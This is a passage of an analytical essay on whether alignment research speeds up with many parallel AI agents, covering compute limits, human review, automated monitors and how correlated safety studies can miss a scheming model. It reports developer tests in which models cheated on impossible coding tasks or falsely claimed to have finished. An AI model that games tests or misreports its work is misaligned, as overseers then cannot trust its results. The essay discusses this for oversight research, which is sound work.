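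Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared, although that agent did use real data and spent its whole budget in about two days. They had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work, and more capable models have come out since. The result is good evidence about mid-2026 agents on two hard questions, but weaker evidence about how long the limitation will last.

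More agents might have helped if someone had organized them differently. A laboratory could assign one agent to each of the early hypotheses and require it to run a proper test before giving up. Nobody has tried this on these questions, and it would also require a way to pick out the best papers. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw, and the human authors agreed with many of its criticisms. But since both final papers were bad, no one knows whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

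## Why do new concepts and the choice of agenda resist added labor?

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested needed a better idea of what to try more than they needed extra labor. Soares thinks alignment theory is usually in this position. He makes the case in two short posts, the one with the toy model and another called *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*, and it comes down to three claims:

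- People often can't state the later questions in a field until they have cleared up earlier confusions.
- The people who build a framework may be unable to see past it, so the field has to wait for a new generation.
- Strong researchers tend to start their own programs instead of speeding up one another's.

Early in a line of research, people often haven't decided what a key term means. Suppose researchers want to keep a model's persona, the character it adopts in conversation, stable during training. Africa lists several things a persona could be, including a state the model tends to return to, a hidden factor behind many of its behaviors, or a cluster of similar patterns in its internal activity. If a persona is a state the model returns to, researchers should measure how hard they must push the model before it stops returning. If it is only a cluster, there may be no such threshold, and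 in that case a hundred agents assigned to measure it would waste their time.

Soares argues that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. Students learn enough from those concepts to understand the problem, and some are young enough to find a new way of looking at it. He cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents die. If alignment needs three such generations, he thinks five years would hardly be enough, however many people joined the field.

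Soares uses "stacking" to mean that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He doesn't see this among the leaders of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, have separate programs, and neither would go faster if the other joined it. Soares thinks good support can perhaps double a leading researcher's speed, but he has tried to get several leaders to work in the same direction and failed.

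Only the claim about confusions implies that research must strictly be done in sequence. Researchers whose efforts don't combine can still work at the same time, and ten programs that don't help one another are still ten separate attempts at the problem. The claim about generations is partly about human careers, so it may not apply to AI agents.

### Einstein, Grothendieck and quantum theory

Soares cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry in support of his argument. He doubts that either could have happened unless some researcher had retreated "to a mountain lair for a handful of years".

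General relativity is a fairly good example of work that resists added labor. Einstein had the central idea in 1907 and the final equations in 1915, and it is hard to see how a hundred assistants could have cut those eight years to one. But in 1912 he got important help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to a way of describing curved spaces that other mathematicians had developed for their own reasons. Part of the work had therefore already been done in parallel, by people who did not know that physics would need it.

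Grothendieck fits less well, because a group worked on his vision at the same time. He did much of this work in the 1960s at an institute near Paris, where he ran a large seminar. Jean Dieudonné helped him write the main treatise, Jean-Pierre Serre supplied many of the ideas he built on, and students developed and wrote up large parts of the theory.

Quantum theory is better evidence for the claim about generations. Planck started it in 1900, and physicists spent 25 years patching the old theory before a new one replaced it. Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac were both 23 when they made their first big contributions in 1925. But Max Born was 42 when he worked with Heisenberg, and Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his equation. Once the new ideas appeared, several groups developed them within about two years.

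These examples are also a biased sample, because they are famous successes remembered for the individuals behind them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin ran a more systematic test in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using areas of the life sciences where a leading researcher had died early. Afterward, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, and people outside that circle published more. These outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This partly supports Planck, but the outsiders were not necessarily from a new generation.

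A laboratory can easily get newcomers of this kind, since a new copy of a model has no reputation to defend and can start without any record of earlier attempts. But every copy has learned from the same literature, including any bad concepts in it. It is an open question whether new copies can think beyond a framework they learned in training.

### Replies to Soares

One reply is that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, while engineering work is much easier to divide among people. For instance, technology advanced quickly in wartime, when governments assigned huge numbers of people to it. Soares's defenders accept this but say that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. They agree that once there is a framework, a great many engineers could work on it at once.

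The crux is whether alignment already has a good enough framework. In the August study, agents reduced ten kinds of bad behavior in small models using mostly known training methods, which suggests that some alignment work is already engineering. Soares could answer that these models are too weak to show the problems he has in mind, and the study doesn't provide evidence against that.

Some concepts also can't be developed until there are suitable systems to study. Interpretability researchers could make little sense of the parts of small networks trained to read handwritten digits, but they could mostly understand deeper networks trained on photographs. In Soares's model, waiting helps theory, but for questions like these, a freeze on capabilities would only prolong the wait.

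Another reply is a proposal to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that about 1 percent will succeed. If their chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one. But teams that read the same papers will tend to fail together, so the real chance is lower. And if the work takes any team at least ten years, adding teams can't produce a success sooner.

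Failure to stack may also depend more on the people than on the work. Someone with experience in academia guessed that only one pair of competent researchers in 200 to 1,000 would share an outlook on a new problem and get along well enough to speed each other up. Ten leading researchers make 45 pairs, so at those odds the chance that any pair would match is only 4 to 20 percent. A thousand researchers make almost 500,000 pairs, and hundreds should match. If the guess is roughly right, researchers in a larger field would stack better, provided they could find one another. Copies of one model share an outlook from the start, but that also makes them converge on the same ideas.

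Soares wants people to protect the time available for serial work, but nobody knows exactly which work that is. Suppose four theories look equally promising and only one leads to a solution. A year spent on any one of them has a one in four chance of bringing that solution closer. Parallel work may be the best way to find out which theory matters, as when Anthropic's researchers read a batch of transcripts and discovered that their whistleblowing test was confounded. This weakens the case for favoring work merely because it looks serial, though it doesn't refute Soares.

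### Do small teams have more new ideas?

The study of science offers larger samples than the lives of great physicists. The best-known result is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which *Nature* published in a later version in 2019. They analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects with a disruption index:

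D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its sources. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one source, and C is the number that cite a source but not the paper. If A is 60, B is 20 and C is 120, then D is 0.2. A score near 1 means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treated it as one more step in existing work.

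As team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. A solo author was as likely as a five-person team to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. People who work alone may choose different subjects, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

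However, the index has a serious problem, which is that it can fall just because a paper cites more sources. Suppose the paper in the example had listed ten more. Its influence would be the same, but some of the 60 papers in A would now also cite one of its sources and move to B, and C would grow. If A fell to 40, B rose to 40 and C rose to 360, D would drop from 0.2 to zero. Larger teams cite more sources, so Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from their papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

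Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its sources separately and averages the results. It was better at identifying recognized breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. Larger teams were again more disruptive on this index.

Lingfei Wu, first author on the original study, and two colleagues have since replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They object that the new index classifies almost all important work as disruptive. Their example is a Nobel-winning paper that reported creating an unusual state of matter in sodium soon after another team had done so in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which seems reasonable for work that extended someone else's discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. When they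 compare papers with the same number of references, they still find that team papers are more likely than solo papers to be in the 5 percent that most strongly develop earlier work.

The evidence on both sides has gaps. Huang and Xie's random deletion of references may make large teams look too disruptive. Someone who cites only five sources probably chooses the most relevant ones, while five drawn at random from a list of thirty will include minor ones that later papers rarely cite. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes the mix of sources. The test by Lin and colleagues covers only the developmental end of the scale, so it doesn't show that small teams are still ahead at the disruptive end.

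The effect may also be very small. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) finds that, with controls for citation practices, disruption rises slightly with team size and differs by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25. Organizing a laboratory around either result would be a mistake.

Even if Wu and colleagues are right, their finding is about how to organize labor, not whether to add it. A laboratory with a thousand agents could run them as a thousand solo researchers. One of their results is a warning about how to manage those agents. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be because a funded team feels bound to its proposal. The agents in the April study had similar trouble when they had to carry out ideas written in advance.

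### Crowded fields

A thousand researchers working alone would still have to notice one another's ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study what happens as a field publishes more papers.

They expected crowding to slow new ideas in two ways. Readers with too much to read judge each new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so an idea that doesn't fit gets ignored. New ideas also compete for attention, and none gets it for long enough to spread through the field.

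The citation patterns matched these predictions. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers tend to stay on top. The share of new papers in the top 5 percent for disruption falls from 8.8 percent at 1,000 papers a year to 3.6 percent at 10,000 and 0.6 percent at 100,000.

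Although these shares fall as fields grow, the number of highly disruptive papers rises. The shares imply about 88 such papers a year in the small field, 360 in the middle one and 600 in the large one. The large field therefore publishes a hundred times as many papers as the small one but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which corresponds to an exponent λ of about 0.4. For a laboratory whose agents cost little, seven times as many new ideas might be well worth a hundred times the labor, if anyone could find them among the other papers.

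The estimate is rough because Chu and Evans use the same disputed disruption index, and because papers are not the same as researchers. Fields also get older as they grow, which could produce the same pattern, but Chu and Evans find that field size still matters when they control for the year (*Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*). A tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. Growth doesn't always concentrate attention, however. According to *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008), citations in three broad fields, including medicine and the social sciences, became more evenly spread as science grew enormously.

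The supplement also has evidence on Soares's claim about generations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, the field's size when authors published affected how often they cited the most famous papers 16 to 30 times as much as its size when they started. Researchers who entered when the field was small did not keep citing widely after it grew, which they would have done if early training had fixed their habits. Older researchers therefore adapt to their surroundings, at least in what they cite. This is only weak evidence against Planck, because giving up a favorite theory is much harder than changing a reference list.

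The agents in the August study converged on the same kinds of training, even though every agent could see the whole leaderboard. Crowding might still affect agents less than people, because agents can read far more.

### Can people divide a proof?

Pure mathematics should be hard to do in parallel, since each step of a proof depends on earlier ones. The simplest way to use added labor is to keep one theorist and give all their other work to other people. Assistants can look things up and write code, and experts can explain unfamiliar fields on demand. If others could do half of the theorist's weekly work, Amdahl's law implies at most a twofold speedup, which matches Soares's estimate of what support can achieve.

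Some mathematicians have tried dividing the proof itself. In 2009, Timothy Gowers invited anyone to post small ideas on his blog for a new proof of a known theorem in combinatorics. Participants in this first Polymath project found the main argument in about six weeks. Many people contributed to the same chain of reasoning, and someone who was stuck often got the next step from a stranger within hours. But Gowers had chosen the problem and suggested a strategy before he invited them.

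A later Polymath project shows more clearly that a crowd can improve existing methods faster than one person could, but the largest advances in method came from individuals. In 2013, after years of working alone, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group then improved his method and lowered the bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, found a different method that lowered it to 600, and the group combined his ideas with theirs to reach 246. Terence Tao, who led the group, found much the same new method as Maynard at about the same time, so perhaps the field had advanced far enough for someone to find it.

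Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024, divided its work much further. It set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 separate questions. Volunteers and automated provers answered all of them in less than seven months and checked the answers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Software settled most of the questions early, but the hardest few took months and required new constructions. Somebody had to decide that these laws were worth comparing before any of this work could start.

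### AI mathematics in 2026

AI has recently changed this. In March 2026, Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined mathematics 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. The best models then solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and he inferred that well-defined mathematics was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. The best model scored 37.5 percent on Tier 4, which contains research-level problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

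Those problems have known answers, but OpenAI has also worked on unsolved problems. In May an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

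Then, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it thought significant enough, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains, so the ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9 percent, does not measure the model's success rate.

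Mathematicians have not yet verified most of this. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Even if a large share of the results turn out to be wrong, Africa's expectation of a lag now looks mistaken, at least for problems that someone has already stated.

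The small amount of labor behind each math result matters most for parallel work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A laboratory can work on thousands of these problems at once because they are independent, but each proof was mostly one agent's chain of reasoning.

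These proofs are evidence against the view that theory must take decades. A good enough model seems to finish in an afternoon a chain of reasoning that can take a mathematician years. The speed came from a better model, however, and a freeze on capabilities would rule out further improvement. Nothing in the release suggests that ten thousand copies of the models available in March would have found the same proofs. But if the freeze came after such a model existed, laboratories could run as many copies of it as they liked.

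### Finding the right statement

Every problem OpenAI gave its model had already been stated, and mathematicians had often spent years getting the statement right. In alignment, that work often hasn't been done. Africa writes that three of the five agendas he follows explicitly say they haven't found the right precise questions.

Solving a badly stated problem could do harm in alignment. Suppose researchers define deception as a certain internal state, and an agent proves that a model never enters it. If the definition misses some kinds of deception, even a correct proof would give false reassurance that the model doesn't deceive.

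A mild version of this has already happened with Navier–Stokes, where the problem is old and precise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the proof in Lean is not the one in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen could compare both proofs with an agreed problem statement, but there would be no such statement for a new definition of deception.

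It is also unclear how much of the thinking in these results was new. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes followed a method similar to one that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted the method, which OpenAI denies. For most of the October results, outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

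A proof that nobody understands may not help people ask the next question, either. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI has since asked groups of experts to explain some of its newer results, including a claimed disproof of an assumption that hundreds of computer science papers rely on. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the group includes the scientists who first proposed the assumption. But OpenAI says its disproof of Erdős's conjecture has already led to further work, so people can sometimes build on such results quickly.

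Agents may be more useful for testing statements than for finding them. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automating experimental alignment research could greatly help with automating conceptual research. For example, competing definitions of a persona make different predictions about what happens when someone trains a model to act out of character. If a persona is a state the model returns to, the model's old behavior should come back after a small amount of this training. Agents could run hundreds of these experiments at once on different models. The experiments would only compare definitions already proposed, but if every definition fails, the results might suggest a better one. Africa thinks that tools for turning definitions into testable predictions could suddenly make much of this work easier to automate.

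### Choosing an agenda

A choice of agenda is harder to test than a choice of definition because the feedback is slow. The best test is whether the agenda helps to align a very capable system, but that result comes at the end, and a negative result may come too late. Until then, researchers have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the agenda produces results, AI companies use its methods, and other researchers cite it.

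These signs can take years to appear. Chu and Evans estimate that in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, a paper that reaches the most cited 0.1 percent typically takes nine years to get there. Wu and colleagues scored papers on how long they waited for their main burst of citations, and found that the average score for one- and two-person teams was four times that of ten-person teams. Judging agendas by early citations would therefore favor the work of large teams. Early results can also mislead, as the rush into interpretability showed.

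A laboratory with plenty of agents could instead give every agenda a short trial. Suppose exactly one of five agendas would work, and a six-month trial looks promising 80 percent of the time for the right agenda and 30 percent for each of the others. One promising trial raises an agenda's chance of being the right one from 20 to 40 percent. Three independent trials that all look promising raise it to 83 percent, so running more copies of each trial is worthwhile.

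But this works only if six months is long enough for the right agenda to show promise. If the right agenda is a theory that produces nothing useful for five years, almost every trial of it will look bad, and running a thousand trials will make the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer. Hyperparameter sweeps can drop weak settings after a short run because early scores usually predict later ones. Nobody has shown that this is true of agendas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on sensible hypotheses after small experiments, and short trials of agendas would risk the same error.

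The results of the trials would also be hard to compare. Researchers on one agenda might report the share of a performance gap they had closed, those on another the share of a model's behavior they could explain, and those on a third a theorem about idealized agents. Deciding how much each result is worth requires the same judgment the trials were supposed to replace.

Quick trials are better at exposing specific obstacles. Google DeepMind has worked on debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Africa says that the work went slowly even with a strong team and that many of the obstacles were hard to foresee. For instance, when several models served as a jury, their verdicts were too similar to count as independent. A few dozen agents might have discovered that in a week. The team would then have known what to fix, but still not whether debate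 was the right agenda.

With enough added labor, a laboratory could also postpone the choice and run every agenda at full strength, which human research groups rarely have enough people to do. The agendas would still compete for the computing power to run experiments, and the laboratory would eventually have to decide which agenda's methods to trust with its next model.

Agents might eventually become good at this kind of judgment. Africa doubts this will happen soon, but he considers the possibility that taste is just reasoning and search that people do by intuition. He recommends testing whether models can propose research directions and rate them well. A test that shows a model the past state of a field and asks which agenda would succeed works only if the model wasn't trained on the later literature, which contains the answer.

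## What holds parallel work back once agents are plentiful?

Suppose a laboratory has chosen an agenda, split most of the work into independent pieces and assigned them to ten thousand agents. The agents still have to share the laboratory's chips. People have to direct them and read at least some of their output, and somebody has to combine thousands of results into a judgment about whether a model is safe. Any of these can slow the research even if no agent has to wait for another's results.

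### Computing power

Agents and their experiments both need chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own staff use agents, suggests that running the agents already takes a lot of them. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. At $2 an hour for a GPU, $7,000 would rent about 146 GPUs for a full day. The agents probably use fewer GPUs than that, because customer prices also cover other costs and profit. Chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time, and there may be few spare chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

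Suppose a laboratory has 100 agents and enough chips for 100 experiments a day, one per agent. If it then gets 100 times as many agents but only twice the capacity for experiments, 10,000 agents share 200 experiments a day, and each agent gets one every 50 days. If each experiment is as informative as before, the research goes twice as fast, and the laboratory could switch off 98 percent of its agents without slowing it down.

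But the extra agents could make each experiment more useful. Fifty agents could each propose an experiment for the same slot, and the lab could run the best one. Agents could also look for bugs before a run starts, or find a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Cutting waste would help too, since the agents in *ComputeWise* spent only about half of their GPU time on necessary work.

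How much this adds depends on how far labor can replace experiments. Economists measure this with σ, the same elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses for research tasks. If labor and experiments matter equally at the start, a standard formula for the pace of research is

pace = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is the amount of labor and E is the number of experiments, both relative to their starting levels. In the example, L is 100 and E is 2.

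| σ | How well labor replaces experiments | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 2 times |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 3.9 times |
| 1 | Moderately (the formula becomes √(L × E)) | 14 times |
| 2.6 | Well | 37 times |

Even the last row is far below 100, and none of them subtracts anything for duplicated work.

Existing estimates of σ cover the whole range of the table. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. σ was about 2.6 when they counted total computing power, but about zero when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models of the time each company could run. The results differ because the largest models grew along with the companies' computing power, so the number of large experiments a company could run grew much less than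 its computing power did. Which estimate to use depends on whether small experiments can predict what will happen in large models.

Another way to measure the limit is by how much faster research labor would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives its author's guess of about 5 times and a figure of around 8 times for the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic has said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it sees from its model Mythos, which the post's author takes to mean about 40 times. If the same relationship held for larger gains, making research labor 100 times faster would speed up progress about 7 times on the first estimate, 5 times on the second and 2.4 times on the third.

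Part of this disagreement may be about what "productivity" means. An employee who uses agents to do four times as much may be counting work that wasn't worth doing before, which is different from finishing the same research in a quarter of the time. Staff surveys also measure productivity poorly. METR (2026) criticized the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey of how its staff used a model, and METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. All three estimates are also about faster labor, and extra copies at ordinary speed would help less.

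A shortage of chips may hold back alignment research less than it holds back AI development. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities research. In the August study of ten alignment failures, for example, each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. But Carlsmith adds that researchers would have to try different kinds of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, if the ordinary kind turned out to produce models that scheme. That could become very expensive.

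Those experiments would also be slow, because a training run has a minimum length. If each run took three weeks, researchers could do at most eight in sequence during a six-month freeze, however many chips they had.

A freeze could also free up chips used for other work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the rest moved to safety, safety research would have about 17 times as much computing power.

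During a freeze, someone would have to make sure that the freed chips went to alignment research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. OpenAI concludes that chips freed by new controls will naturally flow to other research, but that need not be alignment research.

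### People who direct and review the agents

OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

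These figures are self-reported. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI also doesn't report how long the interventions took, which matters a lot because answering an agent's question can be quick, but rescuing a failing project could take most of the day.

Suppose a task that would take a person six hours needs a 15-minute intervention half the time when an agent does it, and checking the finished work always takes an hour. One person can then oversee about seven tasks in an eight-hour day, which replaces about 43 hours of human work. Adding agents wouldn't raise this number. Eliminating the interventions would raise it only from seven tasks to eight, while halving the checking time would raise it to almost thirteen.

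Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company found that human review had become the bottleneck and called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Non-coding work can also limit the gains from faster coding. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where faster coding can't make up for a lack of non-coding work. If researchers used to split their time equally between the two, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His argument is still a reason for caution about measuring research by the amount of code, because agents can keep writing code after the useful ideas have run out.

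In September, Anthropic published more detail in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No area Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. These figures are self-reported too, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

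People could not watch 30,000 agents, so Anthropic uses two automated monitors. One checks every action before it takes effect. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. The other reviews transcripts afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person, Mint reports. If each flagged transcript took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take more than 400 full-time employees.

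This saves a lot of human attention if the monitors choose the right 50. But they look for dangerous behavior, not bad research, so if an agent misinterprets an experiment in good faith, they probably won't flag its transcript.

AP (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a large speedup for a whole company, but small relative to the number of agents. It also can't be credited to agents alone, because Anthropic presumably had more staff and chips too. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations are also quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

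### Research that experiments can test

Reviewers can check some research much more reliably than the rest. Carlsmith groups research by what people can use to check it.

The easiest case is work that tries to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model agrees with users who are wrong. The next easiest is what he calls normal science, where people ask whether an explanation fits the data and what new results it predicts. Most of what he calls empirical alignment research is like this. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Any proposed explanation for this can be tested with another experiment. Mathematics also belongs here, because people can check it reliably.

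Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle by the time people need an answer, so researchers have to rely on thinking and arguing. Examples include plans for aligning systems that don't exist yet, descriptions of how such systems might become dangerous, and overall arguments that a model is safe.

Whether research is conceptual is a separate question from whether it can be done in parallel. Einstein's relativity took years of connected thought, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A hundred agents could each write a description of how AI might escape human control, all at the same time, but a laboratory might have no good way to tell which descriptions were right.

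Work can also move from one group to the other. Discussions of deceptive models used to be almost entirely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of the claims on real systems.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He is more worried about conceptual research, since philosophers and people who try to predict the future have long disagreed without settling much. He worries that people won't know when to trust AI's conceptual work. He doesn't claim that AI will necessarily be bad at it, and he already found models useful for thinking through such questions in 2025.

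He also thinks laboratories might not need much new conceptual work to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best people. But someone would still have to combine the results of many experiments into one judgment about whether that AI was safe to use, and no single experiment can check that judgment.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this last step could go disastrously wrong. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they deliberately assume that the agents aren't scheming. Their argument is roughly this:

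1. Before a laboratory releases a new model, agents and people produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be reckless to give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happened. Researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal.
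3. People make systematic mistakes in judgments like this. If people's approval is the training signal, agents will learn to make those mistakes too.
4. The mistakes that remain after review will be mostly of the kinds that reviewers don't notice.
5. The assessment then has to combine many results that share weaknesses. Treating them as independent makes it overconfident, even if each result is correct as far as it goes.
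6. In most sciences, later failures expose errors like these. In alignment, the failure that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous model.

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Physicists, for example, believed for decades that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think agents could make the problem worse, partly because they make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, and the model could infer from the name that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check the file name.

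More agents add to the pressure on reviewers, who may spend less time on each paper if a hundred times as many arrive. Eventually, the agents' arguments may use concepts that no person can understand.

Bowkis and colleagues claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by hiding comparable errors of both kinds in a large body of alignment research. They cite tests published by the developers, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. These results show that agents produce misleading work under pressure, but the researchers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many like them are still fairly easy to catch.

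The second half of the argument, about combining results, needs fewer assumptions, since it applies even when every study is sound.

### Why ten studies can be worth three

Bowkis and colleagues point out that if agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming, all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. Their example is the persona selection model, the theory that training mostly selects a character for the AI to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

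Suppose that before the studies there is a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming model passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten studies. Its overall chance of passing them is then just over 10 percent. A model that passes all ten still has a 2.5 percent chance of being a schemer, about a hundred times higher than in the first calculation. The ten studies provide only as much evidence as about 3.3 independent ones, since a scheming model would have the same chance of passing that many.

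Another ninety passes on studies of the same kind would lower the probability only from 2.46 percent to 2.44 percent. A single pass on an equally good study that didn't depend on the theory would lower it to about 1.2 percent.

A similar thing happens when researchers average several measurements. If n studies estimate the same quantity equally precisely, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then together they are worth

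n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent studies. When r is 0.3, ten studies are worth 2.7, and a thousand are worth 3.3.

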